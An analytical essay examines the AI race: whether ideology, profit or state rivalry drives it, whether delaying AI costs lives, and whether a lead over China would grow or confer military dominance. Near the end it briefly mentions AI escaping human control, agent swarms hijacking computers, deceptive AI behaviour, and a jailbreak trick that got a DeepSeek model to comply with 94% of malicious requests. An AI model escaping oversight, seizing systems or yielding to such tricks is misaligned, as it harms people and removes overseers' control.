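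The best evidence for the causal claim is the history Gebru gave in the same discussion. Elon Musk and Peter Thiel invested in DeepMind, which was founded with the explicit aim of building AGI. When Google bought DeepMind, Musk became alarmed and helped start OpenAI. Later, some of OpenAI's staff decided that it wasn't careful enough and left to found Anthropic, which raised hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud. Gebru recalls that many people in the field laughed when Musk first talked about the dangers of AI. The profits then available from AGI seem unlikely to have been the main reason for founding DeepMind, or for founding OpenAI as a nonprofit.

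But the same history suggests that wanting a utopia isn't enough to start a race. Somebody who only wanted AI to cure diseases could have left the work to DeepMind. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic acted because they didn't trust the leading developers to build AI safely. They needed to believe both that the prize was enormous and that the wrong people might get it. Warnings about AI contributed a good deal to their distrust.

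### Whether the people who warn are part of the cause

This complicates a common reply to Gebru and Torres, that the movements they blame also produced the leading warnings about AI. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* compares two people whom Gebru and Torres place in the bundle. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity. Marc Andreessen thinks that people who push for delay are to blame for the deaths of sick children. You can't tell from a label that covers both of them whether a person will speed AI up or try to stop it.

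Brennan grants that the two men share assumptions that outsiders easily miss, such as that the future will get very strange very soon and that our descendants should spread among the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held all of them, when many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to transcend humanity. Going by Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres seem to partly concede this, since they say that the ideologies drive the race even though not everyone building AGI subscribes to them. Brennan also thinks that the underlying disagreement is about facts, because anyone who believes that AI could kill everyone within thirty years has a reason to worry about it, whatever their views on the far future.

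Torres answered in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Torres argues that the book's title is incomplete, because Yudkowsky and Soares mean that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence soon. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, stated that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and that it wanted humanity to build them once people knew how to do so safely. Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but doubts that anyone could ever control one, and so wants a permanent ban.

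This seems a fair description of what Yudkowsky and Soares hope for, and the institute's own words support it. But it is a weak explanation of who is driving the race, because people who would happily wait fifty years for superintelligence aren't in a hurry to build it.

A better argument for Torres is that the warnings sped up the race, whatever the people giving them wanted. DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky helped start. Sam Altman tweeted in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, in part by helping DeepMind get funding and by influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, so I wouldn't put much weight on "more than anyone else", but he was in a position to know why people started OpenAI.

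The AI Now Institute argues more generally that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because investors and generals who hear that AI might overpower humanity also hear how powerful it could be. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which the institute carries on its website, argues that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it.

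Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist foundation that mostly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million. It also funded CSET and RAND, two research organizations that helped to shape the Biden administration's policy of denying advanced chips to China. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses all this in an article attacking the race narrative. The movements therefore helped to pay for both the race and some of its critics, which is more consistent with Brennan's picture of them than with a single ideology.

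### Visions that serve the companies

O'Sullivan focuses more on how AI executives benefit from their predictions than on whether they believe them. An executive who warns of catastrophe while building the technology can pose as its reluctant guardian and claim that this role requires enormous investment and little regulation. Talk of a distant machine god also draws attention away from what AI is doing now, such as setting the pace of work in warehouses. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) similarly describes a thriving culture of overpromising in the industry.

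O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI in November 2023. The board, which was supposed to put humanity's interests first, fired Altman over concerns about his candor. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned, and most of the board members who had voted to remove him lost their seats. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was about profit".

If that is right, it casts doubt on the essay's other claim, that the prophecy of superintelligence creates the race by attracting money and talent. A vision that gives way whenever it conflicts with profit may have no real effect. O'Sullivan could reply that the vision had its effect earlier, by bringing in the staff and the billions that made OpenAI worth fighting over. That is plausible, but it makes the vision a means to profit and leaves open whether some other means would have worked as well.

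### The race without the utopia

Companies and governments might be racing even if nobody believed the utopian promises, because they have other reasons to hurry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists ordinary rewards for speed: market share for whoever arrives first, better access to talent and data, and a chance to set the industry's standards. A company that spends an extra three months on safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so all of them test less than they would like and end up in about the same relative positions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies similar reasoning to states, which feel they must adopt AI quickly to stay secure.

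Rivalry between states led a government to fund AI before the term AGI existed. In the 1980s, according to the AI Now Institute, the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a program to advance AI. Officials hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate the field. The program failed, and no race on today's scale followed. The example shows that governments will pursue AI out of rivalry, but not that rivalry would make them continue doing so for long.

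Some of the visionary language is also tied to money. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to reporting in *The New Yorker* that Transformer cites.

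Still, profit and promises are hard to separate completely. Investors who put billions into a company that is losing money are acting on a belief about the future, and they got part of that belief from people who talk about AGI. A forecast that AI will do most of the world's paid work can move them even if they don't care about utopia. Those who think profit drives the race can fairly argue that the moral and cosmic parts of the vision add little motivation beyond the expectation of getting rich. Profit also explains the present race better than its beginning. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI is far larger than anything the effective altruists gave, and a company with customers and shareholders has reasons to hurry that its founders may not have had.

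### Evidence that would separate the explanations

How to slow the race depends on which explanation is right. If the promises drive the race, better stories and an agreement to share the benefits might slow it. If profit and rivalry are enough to drive it, the companies could stop promising utopia without slowing down, and only rules that bind all of them would help.

One way to test whether belief drives the race is to see what people do when belief and money favor different choices. The critics' case would be stronger if returns disappointed and the leading companies kept spending on superintelligence even though cheaper products would pay better, and weaker if they quietly redefined their goal and sold office software. The OpenAI episode is a poor test because employees could believe both that Altman would get them to AGI and that their shares would be worth more with him there.

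Private records would also help show what people sincerely believe, since a sales pitch is meant for outsiders. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who wrote that President Biden's senior officials were unusually blunt in background conversations, and that every move was calculated to keep China from winning. That suggests the officials meant what they said about rivalry. It doesn't show where they got the idea, and the same work quotes a passage arguing that the AGI race that actually exists is mainly between American companies. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* finds mostly commercial motives among military suppliers and their investors, but sincere conviction in the early writings of Amodei and Altman, which are useful evidence because the two men had less to sell at the time.

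An even better test would compare people who face the same rival but hold different beliefs about AGI. The last two American administrations come close. According to Transformer, important members of Biden's team thought that AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to build it lasting dominance, and they tried to cut off China's supply of chips. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction", and David Sacks said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. They talked about a race just as much, but wanted to sell more chips abroad and regulate less at home. Belief in AGI seems to have changed what the officials thought they were racing for more than whether they raced. But the two administrations also differed in their donors and their general views on regulation, so experiments that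 vary only what people hear about a race would be a cleaner test.

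## The case that delay costs lives and wealth

The promise of abundance is a reason to build AI quickly even without a rival to fear. Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other misfortunes. If AI could prevent a good share of those deaths, then each day of delay means that people die who could have been saved.

The victims of delay are easy to ignore because nobody can name them. Newspapers print the name of a pedestrian killed by a driverless car, but if a cancer drug that could have arrived in 2034 arrives in 2036, the families of patients who died in 2035 don't know that it was delayed. Economists have long made a similar complaint about drug regulators, who are blamed for approving a bad drug but seldom for delaying a good one.

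### What the advocates of speed promise

Andreessen (2023) makes the harshest version of the argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling the resulting preventable deaths "a form of murder". He describes AI as a "universal problem solver" and lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death it could fix. He also promises wealth, expecting enough cheap intelligence and energy to make all physical goods as cheap as pencils.

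Andreessen says that "we are not Utopians" and that he believes in testing ideas empirically and taking people as they are, all of which Popper would have liked. But shortly before that, he proposes to drive intelligence and energy "to infinity".

Andreessen is wrong to call delaying AI murder. Stopping others from building a cure is worse than not paying for one, but a regulator who holds back a drug until trials show it is safe also stops others from selling a possible cure. Hardly anyone calls that murder, because the regulator is trying to protect patients from the drug. People who want to slow AI say they are also trying to protect people from it. It is much harder to dismiss Andreessen's milder claim that people may die because of delay and that anyone who proposes it should count those deaths.

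The most detailed list of what those lives might gain is from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published in October 2024, well before he proposed slowing down. He guesses that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Among the results he expects are:

- prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases;
- a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths;
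- prevention of Alzheimer's, and cures for most genetic disease and most mental illness;
- a human lifespan of about 150 years;
- as a "dream scenario", economic growth of 20% a year in poor countries.

Amodei warns that the details will almost certainly prove wrong. His five to ten years also begin only when "powerful AI" exists, by which he means millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. The economic forecast is a stretch even on his own figures. He says that 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 would grow to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten. Reaching China's level would therefore take the full ten years, and longer because the population is growing.

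In February 2025 Altman wrote that we can now imagine a world where "we cure all diseases". That September he suggested that with ten gigawatts of computing power AI might work out either how to cure cancer or how to tutor every student on earth. Nobody wants to choose between the two, he wrote, "so let's go build". He gave no reason to think ten gigawatts was the right amount, and he said in the same post that he would soon discuss how to finance the data centers.

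Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy. They go further in *The future of AI is already written*, arguing that full automation is inevitable and that people should hasten it, partly because it could bring cures that greatly extend billions of lives. The essay ends with a job advertisement. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply on Substack, objects that they give "no evidence or argument" for this optimistic picture. The criticism is fair, because most of the essay is about why automation is inevitable and very little is about why it would be good.

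A few months later, Barnett, one of the three founders, made the humanitarian case more carefully. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a decade's delay would let nearly a billion people die whom faster medical progress might have saved. This looks too high even if AI could prevent every death, because about 620 million people die in a decade at the death rate Bostrom uses, although that number will rise as populations age. But even half of 620 million would be an enormous number of deaths. Barnett says he would still gladly accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points.

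He doubts that a delay would achieve anything like that. He argues that planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that a pause would interrupt that kind of learning. A reader who posts as titotal agreed that people adapt to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that they adapt more easily when it spreads gradually.

### Three claims that people make as one

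The argument that delay costs lives contains three separate claims:

- AI will bring the promised benefits.
- Faster progress in AI will bring them sooner.
- Slowing the frontier, meaning the most capable general AI systems, will delay them.

A person can be sure that AI will help to cure cancer and still doubt that a one-year slowdown would postpone the cure by a year. Clinical trials may be the slowest step, in which case faster AI development wouldn't help much. Or existing AI may already be good enough.

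### Whether AI will bring the benefits

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or cheap genome sequencing, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries also came late. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. If a shortage of talented researchers limits progress, then millions of artificial ones might make such discoveries ten times as fast. Amodei doubts they could do it a hundred times as fast, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

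AI has recently proved unsolved theorems, one of the abilities by which Amodei defined powerful AI. These proofs refute the objection, which a skeptic could still make in 2024, that language models only rearrange what people have already written. In "The Gentle Singularity", published in June 2025, Altman predicted that systems able to come up with new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and they did.

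Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) mainly criticizes the same essay. The columnist thinks that many of Altman's statements sound like "hustles" or "pitches", and that even the sincere ones often read like a teenager's first science fiction novel. Results in 2026 have weakened the complaint that the predictions are far-fetched, but not the suspicion about motives, since Altman can be right about what AI will do and still exaggerate how much it will benefit everyone else.

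Mathematics is also about the easiest field in which to verify a discovery, because a computer can check a formal proof. Medicine is harder because drugs have to be tested in people, and AI's record there is much thinner. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which cites a source for each entry, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026.

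The drug closest to approval as an AI discovery is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those who took a placebo. It also beat an existing drug of the same type in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, 2026, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*). But it is doubtful whether AI deserves the credit. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations and targeted a protein that researchers already knew about. Nimbus's own head of research says he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug".

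Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a better test because generative AI proposed both the molecule and the protein it blocks. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained 98.4 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. A larger trial, with about 320 patients in China, began in September 2026 and should report its main results around October 2029.

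Other candidates have failed, among them a drug for the nerve disease ALS from the company Verge Genomics. Bilodeau (2026) writes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the few AI drugs to reach human trials have tended to do better than traditional ones in Phase 1, which tests mostly for safety, but that the advantage might not last. Most drugs fail in later phases. By the FDA's general figures, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass Phase 3, so roughly six in a hundred get through all three. If AI raised the Phase 1 rate to 90% and changed nothing else, about eight would. To do much better than that, AI has to predict whether a drug will work in sick people, which requires knowledge about diseases that may not exist yet.

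Amodei admits that intelligence has limits, including missing data, the complexity of biology, the speed of the physical world, human institutions and the laws of physics. He compares adding intelligence under such limits to hiring more pilots for an air force that has run out of planes. But he expects AI to design and run its own experiments, not just analyze the data biologists give it. Nobody has yet shown how far that will go in medicine. The claim that AI can't discover anything new is out of date, but most of the evidence supports skeptics who say that it hasn't yet proved itself in patients.

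The promise of wealth is also uncertain because the advocates of speed disagree about how people would get it. Andreessen says that technology raises wages and that people will always have plenty of work. Barnett and his co-founders expect machines to take over virtually all jobs. If they are right, most people would need a share of the new wealth that doesn't depend on wages, such as stock or a payment from the state. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to society. But Nordhaus studied American business in the second half of the twentieth century, when most of the nation's income went to workers.

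The argument against delay depends mostly on lost lives rather than lost wealth. If people get rich in 2036 instead of 2035, they lose one year of being rich, which matters a good deal if they are hungry. But someone who dies in 2035 of a disease that becomes curable in 2036 loses the rest of the life they would have had.

### Whether faster AI brings them sooner

Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. Amodei says a candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline alone, both in the United States and in Europe. Even so, if the pipeline has room for more candidates, AI that arrives a year earlier could get new drugs to patients a year earlier. Critics of the rush to build AI sometimes conclude that a year makes little difference, but the length of the pipeline supports that conclusion only if the pipeline is also full.

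If every drug takes eight years to get from discovery to pharmacy, one that AI discovers in 2028 reaches patients in 2036. If a slowdown postpones the discovery to 2029, patients get the drug in 2037, and they would get it a year later however long the trials were. But suppose hospitals and regulators can handle only 100 new candidates a year, and AI already proposes 300. Most of the candidates that a faster AI would have added would wait behind the existing ones, so finding them a year later would harm patients very little unless they were better than those already waiting.

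Few AI drugs have reached trials, so AI hasn't yet filled the long pipeline. Amodei expects this to change, and warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload this system". He wants regulators to prepare now for when AI can replace some of the slow steps. For instance, they could accept computer predictions of whether a drug is toxic in place of tests on several animal species, or compare patients with a simulated control group so that a trial needs fewer volunteers.

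He also argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds only a few months of life and has serious side effects, so it takes a huge study to show that it does more good than harm. A drug that works very well can move much faster, as the COVID vaccines did when regulators approved them in nine months. If AI mostly produces drugs like that, the delays will shrink. But the vaccines also moved fast because governments spent heavily to speed them up and the disease was spreading so quickly that researchers didn't have to wait long for results. A drug against aging might need decades to show whether it works, unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the outcome.

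After regulators approve a drug, somebody has to make it and get it to patients. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the mid-20th century, but it still kills more than a million people a year. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, given a huge effort by charities, companies and governments. He is less confident that AI can fix poverty than that it can invent cures, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to solve with intelligence. Many of the 170,000 people who die each day die because they lack things that already exist, and faster AI research would save them only if it also helped to deliver those things.

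### Whether slowing the frontier delays them

When Andreessen published his manifesto, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Most proposals to slow AI, then and now, target the largest general models. If specialized systems can find the cures, a government could slow the general models without slowing medical AI.

Guy Raveh, another of Barnett's readers, made this suggestion in reply to his essay, giving the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago likewise argues against Mechanize that people can choose which technologies to develop first. Specialized systems are producing results. Pharmaphorum's *AI spots drugs that may be repurposed for priority pathogen* (September 2026) reported that researchers had used AI to sift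 thousands of drug molecules and found some that act against *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia.

Barnett replied that AlphaFold will matter far less than general agents that can do many people's jobs. He argued that medicine relies on whole industries that better research alone can't supply. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners needed plants that could liquefy helium on a large scale, which didn't exist. He therefore predicted that medical AI alone will not cure cancer or reverse aging. General agents might, because they could also help build factories and run supply chains. But Barnett said that "their utility is precisely what makes them risky", so he thinks nobody can remove the danger and keep all of the benefit.

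This answer probably rules out getting everything on Amodei's list from specialized tools. But the helium example also weakens the case for haste, because if cures depend on new industries, even a brilliant general AI has to wait for someone to build them. The example also doesn't show that specialized tools would achieve little. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Because trials take so long, nearly all new drugs that reach patients before about 2030 must already be in testing, and slowing frontier AI development in 2027 would not delay them. The people it might harm are those who would have been saved in the 2030s by drugs not yet discovered.

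Amodei's reasoning about biology doesn't obviously require superintelligence either. He thinks the rate of major discoveries could rise tenfold if there were "a lot more talented, creative researchers". Many AI systems, each about as good as the best human researchers, would fit that description. A ban on superintelligence that allowed such systems might therefore give up less than its opponents say. But such systems would be hard to distinguish from superintelligence in practice, since a system as good as the best biologists may already far exceed the best people at something else. Scientists have hardly had time to find out what today's models can do in a laboratory, and a slowdown in training new models wouldn't stop them from finding out.

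The strength of this argument also depends on who slows down. Barnett and colleagues argue that technology follows a fixed course because inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876, so people would have had telephones about as soon even if Bell hadn't filed. By the same reasoning, an AI company that slows down alone delays the cures very little, because its competitors will develop them at almost the same time. The figure of 170,000 deaths a day is therefore a strong argument against slowing the whole industry, but a weak reason for any one company, or any one engineer answering a job advertisement, to hurry.

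Barnett also argues that anyone who takes the danger of AI seriously should take its benefits seriously too. Nearly every account of how AI might kill everyone assumes that it would be extraordinarily capable, and an AI that capable could also cure diseases and create great wealth. That seems right, but the dangers and benefits need not arrive together. A swarm of AI agents can hijack computers without anyone's approval, while a cure has to go through years of trials and then be manufactured. A slowdown now would therefore give people more time to prepare for dangers that might come soon, and would delay benefits that would mostly have come later.

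Those later deaths count just as much as deaths today. But because the benefits take so long to reach people, there are other ways to make up the time. A country that slowed AI by a year and cut a year from its drug trials, without making them less reliable, would get many of the same cures on the same date. Barnett could answer that the country would save even more people if it shortened the trials and didn't slow AI, and he would be right unless the extra year made AI safe enough to justify the wait.

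## The case that a rival must not get there first

The argument from lost lives works only on people who expect AI to save many of them. Another argument against slowing down asks for no such optimism. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "nothing else would matter". According to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), he also said that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins. The reasoning behind such remarks usually goes like this:

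1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. A small lead in AI therefore grows.
3. A large enough lead becomes military dominance.
4. An authoritarian state would use that dominance to coerce others.
5. So a democracy that slows down alone is in more danger than one that hurries.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* calls the belief in a lasting, possibly permanent lead the dominant view in Washington's AI policy circles.

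### Aschenbrenner's version and its successors

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out every step of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published online in June 2024. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he predicts that AI systems will take over AI research and improve very quickly. He argues that whoever builds such systems first would have billions of automated scientists and could make a century of military advances in less than a decade.

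He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. If AI produces a century of progress in a decade, each year of lead would equal about ten years of progress at the earlier pace, so a country two or three years ahead would have the coalition's advantage.

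Aschenbrenner also fears a dictatorship that never ends. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might turn on them, but robots would obey. He says he worries about this because he doesn't know what the right values are, and would rather trust "mechanisms of error correction". His reasoning is similar to Popper's, since nobody could correct the mistakes of a dictatorship that can't be overthrown.

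He doubts that a treaty would hold, because if a few months' lead on superintelligence is decisive, a country could win by cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained little. He would rather see the democracies get about two years ahead and use part of that lead to work on safety. Once China could see that it wasn't going to win, the democracies would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits.

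Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reached a similar conclusion. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to fund a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence.

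The White House's 2025 *America's AI Action Plan* describes a different race, in which the military and economic rewards go to whoever has the "largest AI ecosystem", so a country could reach superintelligence first and still lose. According to the plan, slow adoption in fields such as healthcare holds AI back more than any shortage of models.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chips, stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and ends up 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Like Lawfare, the company cautions that the contest has no finish line. Its bad scenario is also much milder than Aschenbrenner's. China puts AI to use faster than the United States does, breaks into critical infrastructure and sells cheap AI to poorer countries,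 but it doesn't conquer anyone. A person who accepts Anthropic's forecast would need further reasons to believe that nothing else would matter if a rival got there first.

### Why the fear persuades people who don't want utopia

This argument is mostly about avoiding a loss. In June 2026 Bessent had already called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). People who find Altman's promise of abundance far-fetched may still fear losing what they have, such as an elected government and an army able to defend it.

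Warnings about a rival tend to need less evidence to persuade people than promises of paradise do. People wonder how likely paradise is, but conquest seems to warrant precautions even if it is unlikely. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend and that they might behave responsibly, but still concludes that losing would "risk it all".

People reason this way about insurance, and it can be sound. But insurance is worth buying only up to a certain price, whereas if nothing matters except preventing a rival's victory, no sacrifice is too great. Berlin's worry about a limitless prize therefore also applies to people who would have dismissed the promise of paradise. The fear also makes it easy to forget that the United States and China could stay roughly level, so the United States could fail to lead without China dominating anybody.

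### Whether a small lead grows

AI already does much of the work of building new AI, and Anthropic expects that frontier models "will help build their own successors". But faster research doesn't necessarily widen a developer's lead over its rivals.

Suppose one country follows another along the same path, six months behind, and the leader's AI has just become twice as capable as the follower's. If every doubling takes six months, the leader's AI will always be exactly twice as capable. But suppose AI speeds up research so that each doubling takes 20% less time than the last. About 25 months after the leader started, its AI has doubled in capability eight times and the follower's about four and a half times. The follower is still only six months behind, but the leader's AI is now roughly 11 times as capable. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on this kind of acceleration, which won't happen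 if discoveries get harder to make as fast as AI gets better at making them.

The example also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have stayed close by smuggling American chips, renting them abroad, and distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. An opinion article in the Daily Caller (2025) is at least as wary of Beijing as Anthropic is, but argues that the success of distillation proves that moving first will fail against China. It calls the contest "a fight, where size matters" and argues that Washington should defend the American market rather than American technology.

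Aschenbrenner warns that writing off China would be like writing off Google in late 2022, when ChatGPT seemed to have put OpenAI far ahead. Within a year and a half, Google was competing seriously. The comparison is a good warning against complacency, but it also shows a company recovering from a lost lead. The atomic bomb is another awkward precedent, since the American monopoly lasted only four years. Aschenbrenner could answer, correctly, that AI wasn't doing the research in either case. But then the claim that a lost lead is lost for good is a forecast about a faster kind of progress, with no past case to support it.

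Chips are a better reason to expect a lead to last. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Even a country that had stolen every American method would still need chips to use them. But this advantage comes from owning the factories and the tools inside them, so slowing the training of new models for a few months wouldn't end it.

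### What counts as a lead

Commentators disagree about how far ahead the United States is, partly because they measure different things. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* cites a Stanford survey that put Anthropic's top model just 2.7% ahead of its Chinese counterpart. Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China* says American companies have more computing power and far more revenue. Leavy, however, thinks China is ahead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. These claims could all be true, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* sensibly compares the two countries one layer of the industry at a time.

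Bauschard would count only differences in what one side can do to the other. If China could hack American weapons and American AI could neither detect the attack nor repair the damage, that would matter far more than leaderboard rankings.

By this standard, one of the clearest leads so far came with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. It can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure. That seems right, but how long the advantage lasts depends largely on how quickly engineers fix the flaws.

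### From better models to military power

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months might be decisive. His Gulf War comparison doesn't support this, because if each year of lead is worth ten years of technological progress, three months are worth only two and a half years. He relies instead on sudden new weapons, such as hacking that could shut down an enemy's forces.

Hacking is the most plausible route from a better model to military power, because software needs no factory. Anthropic expects that a government could field new hacking or drone-swarm control abilities within weeks. Missile interceptors and the drones themselves take much longer, and if a country has to build the factories first, its rival has time to catch up. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories quickly, which may happen, but only after many robots have been built.

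Armies also differ in how fast they adopt the AI they already have. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* warns that a three-month gap between models "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at putting AI to military use. It argues that China can put its technology companies to work for the military tomorrow, while the United States has to pass a bill first. If so, slow procurement may harm American security more than a modest slowdown at the AI companies.

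Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle, because China has hundreds of them, while Iraq had none in 1991. Aschenbrenner answers that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and cheap interceptors could stop any remaining missiles.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would do little to help a state seize large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed one. A disarming strike would have to disable nearly all of the defender's nuclear forces at the first attempt, and the attacker couldn't rehearse it on the real target. The defender can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, deploy decoys, and make some choices at random, which no intelligence can predict. Even a perfect missile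 shield wouldn't stop a bomb already smuggled into a city.

He is convincing about invasion. He thinks a nuclear state could also resist extortion over its vital interests, but a rival could still put a lot of pressure on it over lesser ones, and on countries such as Taiwan that have no nuclear weapons. His objection therefore weakens Aschenbrenner's worry about conquest more than it weakens Anthropic's milder worries about hacking and influence.

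Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that leaders act on what they believe. If Beijing thinks American AI is about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it might attack even if Fearon is right. Katzke and Futerman use this point to argue against racing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They say that anyone who believes superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to raise the risk of war between great powers. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, published in AI Frontiers, they recall that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.

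### Whether the winner would be in control

The argument also assumes that superintelligence would obey whoever built it. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns in his September essay that AI could escape human control, but treats it as an obedient tool when discussing China. Amodei does write there that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". That is an odd claim, since he bases his warning on an incident involving OpenAI, an American company.

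Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese AI companies are less careful. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but not that American companies could control a superintelligence.

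Fearon remarks that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing to build it would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it. The case for racing is strongest if AI is powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state but not powerful enough to escape its users' control. Such AI may be possible, but nobody knows how long it would stay within those limits while improving itself.

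This danger is one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a two-year lead. A two-month lead, he says, would leave "no margin at all for safety". By his account, a close race is extremely dangerous even for the winner, and his plan depends on the democracies getting well ahead before the most dangerous stage begins. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach judges that later research on deceptive behavior in AI has weakened the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety, and that looser export controls and commercial deals have departed from the security policy Aschenbrenner had expected.

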